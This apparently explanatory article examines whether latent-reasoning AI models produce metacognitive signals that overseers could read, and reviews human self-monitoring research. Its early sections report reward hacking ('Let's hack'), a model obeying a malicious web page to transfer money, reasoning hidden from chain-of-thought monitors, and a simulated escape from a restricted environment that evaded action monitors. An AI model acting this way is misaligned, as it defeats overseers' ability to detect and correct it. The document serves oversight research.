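# Metacognitive Signals in Latent-Reasoning Models as a Channel for Oversight

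## What are latent reasoning and metacognitive signals?

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that an AI model carries out in its internal numerical states, without writing it down as text. Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to control it. For example, someone adding up a restaurant bill in their head may feel that the total is wrong before they find the mistake, and go back over it. That feeling is a metacognitive signal, an internal quantity that tracks how the thinker's own reasoning is going.

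In AI safety, the people and automated monitors that oversee a model's behaviour rely heavily on reading the reasoning it writes out, and latent reasoning leaves them less to read. People don't see most of the steps of their own thinking either, but their feelings of confidence, error and nearness to a solution partly track it. This raises the questions of whether training would give a latent-reasoning model comparable signals, what overseers could learn from them, and whether they could replace readable text.

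### Tokens, hidden states and the chain of thought

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass the list through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers. The list at any point in the stack is called a hidden state, or activation. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token's hidden state draw on those of earlier tokens. After the top layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each run through the stack is called a forward pass.

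Information can therefore move up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones, but it can return to the lower layers only as a token. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than one forward pass allows, the model has to output intermediate results as text and process them again as input. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token carries only about 17 bits of information, while a hidden state holds thousands of numbers.

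A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, gives two reasons to expect this text to be informative. First, on hard tasks a transformer has to use the chain of thought as working memory. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

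Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding good final answers, without grading the chain of thought. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intention to misbehave. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written "Let's hack" in their chain of thought, and one that was tricked by a malicious web page wrote that it was transferring money because the website had told it to. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found in its tests that monitoring the chain of thought can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

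Korbak and colleagues cautioned that a model's written reasoning may be incomplete, because the model can do some of its reasoning in hidden states and write down only the harmless part. They also warned that a model's need to reason in text depends on the transformer architecture, and that new architectures could remove this need.

### Two ways to reason without text

One such architecture is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta described in December 2024. The model reads the question normally, then switches to latent mode at a special marker. In this mode, it feeds the hidden state from its last layer back in as the next input instead of converting it into a token. After a number of these steps, a second marker switches it back and it writes the answer. To train it, the researchers began with examples whose reasoning was fully written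 out, then replaced the written steps with latent ones a few at a time. Because the model doesn't have to choose a single word between latent steps, one hidden state can represent several possible next steps.

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, instead apply the same layers several times to each token. Huginn, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues released in February 2025, has eight layers. Two read the input, a core of four runs repeatedly, and two turn the result into a token. On every loop, the core receives its own previous output and the original input. During training, the researchers varied the number of loops at random around an average of 32. At 32 loops, a token passes through the equivalent of 132 layers. Users can choose the number of loops when they run the model.

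Ouro, a family of looped models from Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues (October 2025), repeats its whole stack of layers up to four times. It also has a stopping gate, which is trained to end the looping when further loops are no longer worthwhile.

Coconut replaces stretches of written reasoning with hidden states. Huginn and Ouro still produce ordinary tokens and can write a chain of thought, but they can do more computation before each token. An overseer can read less of the reasoning the more heavily developers use either method, and researchers now have a measure for this.

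### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform between two points that people can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines this formally using complexity theory. The paper represents the network as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two numbers or transforms one. A circuit's depth is its longest path from input to output, and the network's depth is the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Opaque serial depth is then the greatest depth between readable points, which are normally the tokens.

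Counting this way separates serial work from parallel work. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then combine the sums. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real network, so the method gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds of 4,490 for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and 11,662 for one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

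The depth of an ordinary transformer grows roughly as L × (log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens and D is the length of a hidden state. For a Coconut-style model, this expression is multiplied by the number of latent steps. If the smallest Gemma 3 took a hundred latent steps, its depth bound would rise to about 449,000, nearly forty times that of the 27-billion-parameter version.

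A model's opaque serial depth depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a rule for this that developers can apply before training a model. A readable point must output tokens that took their meaning from training on human material, which excludes hidden states, blends of several tokens and newly invented vocabulary. Under this rule, the depth of a looped model is the depth of one loop times the number of loops, so a 60-layer model that loops twice is as deep as an ordinary 120-layer one. They found no open-weight model with a written chain of thought that had a depth above 17,000. They count gates differently, so this figure is not exactly comparable with the Gemma bounds.

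Depth measures how much unwritten reasoning a model could do, not how much it does. It can also miss problems in the written reasoning. Under the rule used by the team at Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues work, a chain of thought still counts as readable after training has turned it into gibberish. Conversely, Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow that Coconut's hidden states might be partly legible with the right tools, even though they are not text.

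### Metacognition and the three grades of signal

Psychologists' standard picture of self-monitoring comes from a 1990 paper by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens on how people judge their own memory. It has two levels. The object level does the task, such as learning a list of foreign words, and the meta level holds a simplified model of the object level. In monitoring, information from the object level updates that model. In control, the meta level uses the model to start, continue, change or stop the work. A student who judges that she has learned a word and moves on to the next has done both. Because the model is simplified, her judgment may be wrong, and she will then have moved on too soon.

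Nelson and Narens added that control by itself provides no information. A student can drop a word from the list without learning whether they have memorized it. So evidence that an AI model changes course does not by itself show that the model monitors its own reasoning accurately.

In a neural network, the object level could be the computation that produces the answer, and the upward flow could be a pattern in the hidden states that varies with how well that computation is going. Neither requires a separate "self-monitoring module". Three findings about such a pattern are easy to confuse, and an overseer needs to distinguish them.

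A signal is *readable* if an outsider can decode it. Suppose a looped model planning a train journey has left out one of the connections. The signal is readable if engineers can tell from the model's hidden states, before it writes anything, that the plan is probably wrong.

A signal is *used* if the model's own behaviour depends on it. In Ouro, for example, a built-in stopping gate uses the hidden states to determine whether the model loops again. In models without such a component, researchers can test whether a signal is used by changing it artificially and checking whether the behaviour changes.

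A signal is *reported* if the model can state it. For example, the model might answer "60 percent" when asked how sure it is of the journey. That answer reports the signal only if it changes when the internal quantity changes. Otherwise, the model may be imitating how people talk about being sure.

None of these guarantees another. Hidden states can contain information that doesn't affect the model's behavior, and a model can act on a quantity that it has never learned to describe in words.

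### Probes and AUROC

Researchers usually look for a readable signal with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. They run the model on many problems, save the hidden states, and label each case, for example by whether the final answer was wrong. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and a learned constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The score is σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is the set of weights, b is the constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which does the conversion. Researchers then test the probe on problems that were not used to train it.

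The probe could score well without finding self-monitoring, for example by detecting that a question is long and therefore likely to be hard. Length is visible in the question itself, so a fair comparison is with a second classifier given only the question text.

Researchers often report a probe's success as its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a probe that scores answers by how likely they are to be wrong might give three wrong answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct ones 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

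The AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is whether answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. It also doesn't reflect how rare the bad cases are. If 10 answers in 10,000 are dangerous, an alarm that catches 90% of them and goes off wrongly on 10% of the rest will produce 9 true alarms and 999 false ones.

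### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until 2026, the public examples of latent reasoning were research models. On September 1, The Information reported, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the work, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) pointed out that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. A limit of that size means Astra must still write down much of its reasoning on hard problems, and some early critics softened their view after learning of the limit.

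Monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from the information available, still fell. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which another model, called the monitor, had to answer a question about Astra's behaviour on a task. When the monitor was given only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of text. It also did worse when it was given everything. It did better when it was given only actions, though in one test this was because Astra hid confidential figures more clumsily than Sol had.

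OpenAI traced most of the drop to short or empty chains of thought that left out the evidence. The gap mostly closed for longer chains, but it remained in two of the test settings. Astra also had more control over the content of its chain of thought and could do much more without any written reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured that last ability by setting mathematics problems and forbidding any written working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. When AISI first tested Astra, before the September release, it warned that its estimate might be too high because some of the problems could have been in the model's training data.

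OpenAI and its critics disagree about the cause. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 position paper and then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. In the system card, OpenAI claims less. It is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, which leaves open how much architecture explains the rest. Pachocki's explanation is that better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much more capable without written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) independently supports this link with evidence that the better a model predicts text, the more it can do without a chain of thought.

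On the other side, *astra is hard to monitor*, a long LessWrong post, accepts that capability explains a large part of the drop but finds the drop too steep for the earlier trend. It also notes that OpenAI reported in March that reinforcement learning makes models less able to control their chain of thought, whereas Astra's control grew during such training. The post lists recurrent depth and accidental training pressure on the chain of thought as possible causes. Sheffield and colleagues question the comparison with GPT-4 because OpenAI's later models may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or even somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, and they estimate that even a doubling equals years of normal growth.

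In OpenAI's own follow-up, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found some support for each side: better text prediction improves reasoning without a chain of thought, and so do some architectural changes. Outsiders still don't know how much architecture mattered in Astra, because OpenAI has not published the design. Comparing two models with the same training, one looped and one not, would do much to answer that question.

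If OpenAI is right, the outlook for overseers is worse, because ordinary transformers would also need to write less as they improve, and a ban on looped models would not stop that. Overseers also can't simply rely on watching actions instead. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's report of December 2. In one simulation, according to 凤凰网, a monitor checked only actions while models tried to escape from a restricted environment. In the weakest version, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The testers used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs.

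Hidden states are the main place left to look. OpenAI lists monitoring them among the alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring that it is now investigating.

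## How accurately do people monitor their own thinking?

People's judgments of their own thinking are usually better than chance, but far from reliable. They tend to be most accurate when made just after an answer and less accurate when made beforehand. In the best-known experiment on problems solved by sudden insight, where people don't see the steps that led to the solution, their predictions were no better than chance. Such problems are the closest human parallel to latent reasoning.

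### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose Ana answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and says she is 70% sure of every answer. Her calibration is perfect, but her confidence doesn't help find the 30 mistakes. Her AUROC is 0.5 because a tie in confidence between a right and a wrong answer counts as half a success.

Ben answers 70% of questions correctly. He says "95%" on every right answer and "80%" on every wrong one, so his average confidence is 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 80 = 90.5%, about 20 points too high. But his AUROC is 1, because every right answer has a higher rating than every wrong one.

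An outsider who has seen enough of Ben's marked answers can learn that "95%" means he is right and "80%" means he is wrong. Nobody can do this with Ana's ratings, because they don't differ between her right and wrong answers.

The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Ana scores 0.21 and Ben about 0.19, so Ben does slightly better despite his overconfidence. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) splits the score into the variance of the outcomes, plus the calibration error, minus a term for how well the ratings sort right answers from wrong. The variance is 0.21 for both. Ana's other two terms are zero, while Ben has a calibration error of 0.194 and a sorting term of 0.21. Relabelling Ben's ratings would remove his calibration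 error and bring his score to zero.

*Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017), a review of research on how people monitor their reasoning, describes a study that trained university students on difficult logic problems. The students became less overconfident, but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Why the difficulty of the task matters

A high AUROC can come from an easy task. Someone who guesses every answer can't tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so their AUROC will be near 0.5 however good their self-monitoring is. To compare people fairly, researchers have to hold accuracy constant or correct for it.

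Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a correction that is now widely used. It treats each judgment as a reading of noisy evidence. Suppose a person has to say which of two patches of light is brighter. The evidence varies at random around one average when the left patch is brighter and around another when the right patch is. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

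d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is how often the person says "left" when the left patch is brighter, F is how often they say "left" when the right patch is brighter, and z converts each proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. If H is 0.84 and F is 0.16, d′ is about 2.

An ideal observer is more confident the further the evidence lies from the boundary between "left" and "right". Even this observer makes some confident mistakes, so d′ limits how well confidence can distinguish correct answers from errors. The ideal observer's AUROC is about 0.66 at a d′ of 1 (about 69% correct) and about 0.80 at a d′ of 2 (84% correct).

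Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need for their confidence to separate right from wrong answers as well as the real person's does. If someone has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.7, which means that 30% of the evidence behind the decision was lost when the person rated their confidence. Maniscalco and Lau found that people's meta-d′ on a two-choice visual task was close to their d′ but significantly below it.

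The correction is also relevant to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly on a test misjudge their results more than people who do well. Fleming and Lau point out that poor performers should give noisier ratings even if nothing else is wrong with their self-monitoring.

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six large public datasets. From the hardest to the easiest condition, people's AUROC rose by an average of 2.3 standard deviations, while the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ fell by only 0.18. But even with 400 trials a day, the ratio's reliability across days was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ratio is therefore better suited to comparing conditions than to ranking people.

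Meta-d′ was designed for two-choice tasks, so most studies of memory and problem solving use a simpler statistic, gamma. Gamma uses every pair of one success and one failure, leaving out pairs with tied ratings. It is the share of pairs in which the person rated the success higher, minus the share in which they rated the failure higher. It runs from −1 to 1, and when there are no ties it equals 2 × AUROC − 1. Fleming and Lau warn that gamma changes with the difficulty of the task and with people's tendency to give high or low ratings. The direction of the classic findings below is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

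### Judging one's own memory

Joseph Hart's 1965 experiments tested the feeling of knowing, the sense that a forgotten answer is still somewhere in memory. Students tried to answer general-knowledge questions from memory. When they couldn't, they predicted whether they would recognize the answer, and then took a multiple-choice test. They chose the correct answer more often when they had predicted that they would recognize it.

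In 1991 Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky asked people who were learning word pairs to predict whether they would later recall the second word when shown the first. These predictions, called judgments of learning, were much more accurate when people made them after a delay than when they made them immediately. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a 2026 review, describes the same pattern.

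The likely reason is that the two judgments draw on different information. Just after study, the answer comes to mind easily and so feels better learned than it is, according to *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*. After a delay, people have to search long-term memory, as they will in the test. Hughes and Thomas (2022) describe much evidence for this explanation in *When Memory and Metamemory Align*.

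Accuracy also depends on timing across different kinds of judgment. *Stability and consistency of metamemory judgments within a session* compared three kinds in the same people. Confidence after answering had the highest gamma, followed by the feeling of knowing and then judgments of learning.

### Noticing one's own mistakes

People can also detect some errors without feedback. In 1966 Patrick Rabbitt had people press keys as fast as they could in response to signals. They often corrected a wrong press without being told about it, and these corrections were faster than their ordinary responses. William Gehring and colleagues (1993) studied a related brain response, a negative wave in scalp voltage that peaks about a tenth of a second after a wrong press. The wave was larger when the instructions stressed accuracy over speed.

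These errors are mostly slips by people who know which key is right, so the brain can compare the key they pressed with the one they intended. A reasoner who has never worked out the right answer cannot make this comparison.

Some evidence still suggests that people detect errors in their reasoning. Ackerman and Thompson describe experiments in which people solved misleading puzzles, or judged whether a number such as 21 lies halfway between 12 and 30. Their feeling of having made an error was stronger after wrong answers than after right ones. But the participants could not revise their answers, so the experiments could not show whether the feeling would have made them think again.

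### Getting warmer

The evidence so far concerns memory and quick decisions. In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) studied feelings of progress during longer problems. Every 15 seconds, participants marked a line from "cold" to "hot" to show how close they felt to the solution.

People usually solve some of the problems through sudden insight. For example, if water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days, on which day do they cover half of it? (The answer is day 59.) The second experiment compared these puzzles with school algebra problems, such as factoring x² + 6x + 9. Warmth rose gradually before correct algebra solutions, but before insight solutions it rose little until the answer came.

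Participants had also ranked the problems in each set of five by how likely they thought they were to solve each one. For algebra, the rankings predicted success with a gamma of 0.40, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.70. For insight problems, gamma was 0.08, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.54, which was not significantly better than chance. Participants were overconfident about both kinds. They expected to solve 59% of the insight problems but solved 34%, and expected to solve 73% of the algebra problems but solved 55%.

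The share of all participants who solved a problem predicted whether a given person would solve it, with a gamma of 0.77 for insight problems and 0.60 for algebra. This was a much better predictor than the person's own judgment before attempting the problem. The equivalent test for a probe is whether it predicts better than a classifier that sees only the text.

The experiment has weaknesses. Each person's gamma is noisy because each set had only five problems. Metcalfe and Wiebe also admitted that they had no well-defined criterion for an insight problem. They relied largely on how earlier authors had classified the puzzles.

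Later studies avoided this by asking solvers how each answer had come to them. *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues, 2018) found the expected difference between riddles solved with and without an "Aha!" experience. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (Hedne and colleagues, 2016) found no difference when people tried to explain magic tricks. However, that analysis left out 70% of the trials and used only three or four warmth ratings for each of the rest, which is too few to show much about how warmth develops.

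### Solutions that arrive as insights

People are poor at predicting insights, but an answer that comes with a feeling of insight is more likely to be correct. In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (2016), Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues asked people whether they had solved each problem by insight or by analysis. The problems included several kinds of puzzle, such as finding a word that goes with three others ("chair" for "rocking", "wheel" and "high"). In every experiment, insight solutions were correct more often on average. Big Think's *‘A-ha!’ Moments vs. Analysis* reports that 93.7% of insight solutions and 78.3% of analytic solutions were correct, with a limit of 15 seconds per problem.

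Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight reaches awareness only when the unconscious work is complete, whereas people can cut analysis short and guess. Their explanation is supported by the finding that failures of analysis were more often wrong answers, while failures of insight were more often timeouts. If this explanation is right, part of insight's advantage comes from the deadline, which encourages people to guess.

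A later study of more than 400 people, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, found the same advantage for insight answers on three tasks. On the three-word puzzles, insight answers were right 63% of the time and analytic answers 38%. On another task, TriBond, the figures were 38% and 19%. How much to trust a feeling of insight therefore depends on the task, since insight answers on TriBond were right no more often than analytic answers to the three-word puzzles.

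Another problem is that people label a solution after they find it, and they may call it an insight partly because they feel sure of it. If so, "insight" partly means high confidence.

But whether people call a solution an insight does seem to depend on hidden processing. In *Where Does Eureka Come From?*, researchers gave people useful hints that those people could not report afterwards. The odds that people described a solution as an insight were 1.87 times as high with such a hint as without one, after controlling for solution time. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) propose that the feeling of insight signals that unconscious processes have found a promising answer, so the thinker doesn't have to review all the evidence.

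### The feeling of rightness

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Valerie Thompson and colleagues (2011) studied the feeling of rightness that comes with such first answers. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind and rated how right it felt, then reconsidered for as long as they liked and answered again. Researchers using this method often keep the first answer intuitive by setting a deadline or giving people something else to hold in mind.

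Ackerman and Thompson report that people who felt strongly that their first answer was right spent little time rethinking it and seldom changed it, while people with a weaker feeling thought longer and changed their answers more often. This fits the idea that people use the feeling to decide whether to keep thinking, but the finding is a correlation, so the feeling might accompany that decision without causing it.

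People's confidence in their first answers tracks difficulty to some extent. They make more errors on problems that suggest two conflicting answers, and they feel less sure of their first answers to them. But an answer that comes quickly tends to feel right whether or not it is, so people often keep wrong answers. In these experiments, people who ended with the right answer had usually given it the first time.

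Newer work suggests that first answers can contain more than older theories assumed. Most people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark say "two" and don't notice that the Ark was Noah's. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) used the two-answer method in three experiments on such questions. The results led them to revise the view that people who fall for the trick don't sense their error and can avoid it only by deliberately correcting their first answer.

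On longer problems, confidence also helps determine when people stop. In studies that asked for confidence ratings every few seconds, people at first answered only when they were confident, but accepted less confidence as time passed. Participants gave some final answers with confidence as low as 20%, even though they could have said "I don't know". So an observer who sees only that someone has stopped can't infer that they are sure.

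### What the feelings are based on

Hart thought that people have a memory monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, even when they can't retrieve it. On this view, called direct access, the feeling of knowing is based on the stored memory itself. The rival view is that people infer what they know from cues, such as how familiar the question seems or how quickly an answer comes.

Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter (1992) found evidence that people rely on cues to judge what they know. They showed people arithmetic problems and gave them less than a second to decide whether they could recall the answer or would have to work it out. After seeing the same numbers many times, people tended to choose recall even when the operation had changed and they had never learned the answer. They felt they knew the answer because the question was familiar.

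Asher Koriat (1993) had people memorize meaningless strings of letters. The more letters came to mind, the more strongly they felt they knew the whole string, even when some of the letters were wrong. The feeling of knowing is usually accurate even without direct access to the stored memory. Most of what comes to mind is correct, so the amount is a reasonable guide.

In 1997 Koriat extended the idea to judgments of learning, which people may base on features of the material, the conditions in which they studied it, and internal experiences such as ease of recall. These judgments are only as accurate as the cues are informative.

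Experiments have since changed the cues directly. In one that Ackerman and Thompson describe, people judged whether a proposed solution to a problem was correct. They accepted more solutions, right or wrong, when the gap between problem and solution was 50 milliseconds than when it was 150 or 300. People also judge the anagram HIWEN easier than HNWEI because they can pronounce it, although pronounceable anagrams are harder to solve. Familiar subject matter makes people more confident in their logic, even when their background knowledge misleads them.

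Ackerman and Thompson call it "widely accepted" that people judge their thinking from cues, and these results are hard to explain if people sense correctness directly. But some cues, such as the speed of an answer and the conflict between two candidate answers, are by-products of the thinking itself. A person can therefore have inside information about how their thinking is going and still be wrong about whether it has succeeded. A latent-reasoning model's signals could have the same limitation if they track how easily an answer formed.

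## When does human self-monitoring come apart from the thinking it monitors?

People judge their own thinking from cues, so their confidence can mislead them when something changes the cues without changing the thinking. Experimenters can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. Some patients with brain damage give accurate answers while insisting that they are guessing. People also confidently give demonstrably false explanations of their own choices. A simple model of confidence accounts for several of these failures and implies that a monitor can identify a decision as probably wrong only if it has information that the decision didn't use.

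### Accurate answers without confidence

Damage to the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, can blind people in part of their visual field. Some of these patients have what psychologists call blindsight: they can still identify things in the blind area more often than chance would predict, but they say they are only guessing.

In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey used bets to test what such a patient knows. Persaud's *Post-decision wagering* (2009) explains that the person makes a decision and then stakes money on it, winning the stake if the decision was right and losing it if not. Someone who can tell when they are right should bet high on those decisions. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of such methods, adds that money encourages people to use knowledge they might otherwise withhold because they are unsure of it.

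The patient, known as GY, bet high after only 48% of correct responses to stimuli in the blind part of the visual field. Persaud and colleagues argued that this was no better than the 50% expected by chance, and that GY was therefore unaware of being right. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* disputes this use of the figure. Many people dislike losing money more than they like winning it, so changing the size of the bets can by itself change the percentage. The percentage also leaves out bets on wrong answers, so it can't show how well GY's bets separated right answers from wrong ones.

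Another critique, *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*, argues that bets don't show what a person consciously sees. These disputes are about what the bets measure, and they don't affect the basic finding that some patients respond accurately without confidence.

### Raising confidence without raising accuracy

In a choice between two options, evidence against one should count as much as evidence for the other. Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012), in *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision*, found that people follow this rule when they choose, but not when they rate their confidence. Participants watched a cloud of jittering dots for 0.7 seconds, indicated whether it was moving up or down overall, and rated how sure they were. The amount of upward and downward motion varied randomly from moment to moment, and the researchers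 worked out which variations had influenced the choices and confidence ratings.

Extra motion in the chosen direction affected choices about as much as a lack of motion in the other direction, but confidence depended almost entirely on motion in the chosen direction during roughly the first quarter of a second. This preference for supporting evidence is now called the positive-evidence bias. It was barely statistically significant with the moving dots, but it also appeared when people judged which of two flickering patches was brighter.

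Experimenters can use the bias to change confidence alone. In *Does perceptual confidence facilitate cognitive control?*, Koizumi, Maniscalco and Lau (2015) showed 24 students two overlapping sets of stripes, one tilted left and one tilted right, and asked which was stronger. The researchers strengthened both sets together, which added evidence for the right answer but kept the task equally hard. The students' d′ stayed the same on average, but their confidence rose from 2.17 to 2.42 on a four-point scale. *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy* reports the same pattern in a smaller group, with evidence of about nine to one against any change in d′.

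Koizumi and colleagues then tested whether the extra confidence was useful. They told the students to press a key when the stripes tilted one way and to hold back when they tilted the other. With the stimuli that raised confidence, the students were more inclined to press, but no better at pressing at the right times.

Self-monitoring can get worse as performance improves. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people distinguished a stimulus of fixed contrast from one whose contrast varied. When people chose the fixed one, their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right (lower meta-d′) as their answers became more accurate (higher d′).

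Webb and colleagues also trained neural networks to classify images and to predict whether each of their answers was right. The networks developed the positive-evidence bias even though nobody had trained them to. The researchers traced the bias to the training images, which varied in contrast in a way that made it a good strategy, and found that changing the images changed the bias. So training a network directly to estimate its own accuracy can produce confidence that misleads under new conditions.

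Kozyra, O’Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, offer another explanation, which is that people consider more possibilities than the experimenter offers them. In the paper's simplest case, confidence in the chosen option *a* is

confidence = e^(xₐ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₖ))

where each x is the evidence for one of k options. With two options, evidence for the chosen one and evidence for the other have equal and opposite effects. But suppose there are ten options and the nine unchosen ones have equal support. A small change in the evidence for the chosen option then affects confidence nine times as much as the same change for any one of the others.

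The experimental effect is well replicated, but its cause remains disputed. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* notes that models based on the bias usually fit people's confidence ratings worse than some other models, such as those that add noise to confidence. *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination* questions the contrast between choices and confidence. Someone who ignored one option completely would still appear to weigh evidence both for and against their choices, because they would sometimes choose the ignored option and sometimes not.

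### Brain damage and magnetic stimulation

Brain damage can impair self-monitoring while leaving task performance intact. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared seven patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex with 11 patients who had temporal-lobe damage and 19 healthy people. Participants judged which of two circles contained more dots and rated their confidence. The computer adjusted the difficulty so that every group got about 65% right.

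The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was 0.46 in the patients with prefrontal damage, compared with 0.84 in the other patients and 0.88 in the healthy group. Their average confidence was about the same as everyone else's, so nobody could have noticed the problem from that alone. When they had to recognize words from a list, their ratio was a normal 1.04. This suggests that good self-monitoring on one kind of task doesn't guarantee it on another. The patient group was small and the lesions varied, but the matched accuracy makes it unlikely that the low ratio came from the patients being worse at judging the dots.

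In 2010 Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues reported a similar impairment in healthy people after using magnetic pulses to temporarily suppress activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a neighbouring region, on both sides of the brain. Accuracy on a task with briefly flashed shapes stayed near 75%, but meta-d′ fell by about 0.4 relative to d′, compared with sham stimulation.

Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) could not reproduce this in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*. Their first experiment, which kept 53 of 90 recruits after exclusions, found no significant difference between 12 people given prefrontal stimulation and 12 given control stimulation at the top of the head. In the second, which kept 17 of 27 recruits, nobody showed both an impairment after prefrontal stimulation and no change after control stimulation.

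Bor and colleagues suspect that unstable data produced the original result. For 13 of the 20 participants in the 2010 study, at least one of the rates used to calculate d′ or meta-d′ was below 5% or above 95%. Near those extremes, a tiny change in a rate makes a large difference to z in the formula for d′. For example, z is 1.64 at 95%, 2.33 at 99% and 3.09 at 99.9%. When Bor and colleagues restored the unstable data they had excluded from their own study, they also got a significant effect, mostly because the control group had improved.

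The failed replication doesn't rule out a role for the prefrontal cortex. In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor and colleagues accept that other evidence, including lesion studies, supports one. They suggest that safe levels of stimulation may be too weak to cause an impairment, or that the brain may adapt within seconds. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* later reported that suppressing the lateral prefrontal cortex affected metacognition about faces. However, *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness* (Martin, Lane and Hsu, 2022) still described the stimulation evidence as "inconsistent".

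Other stimulation studies have changed the level of confidence. In *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, Mattes and Soutschek (2025) used an electric current to lower people's confidence without changing their accuracy or speed.

### Confident explanations that are wrong

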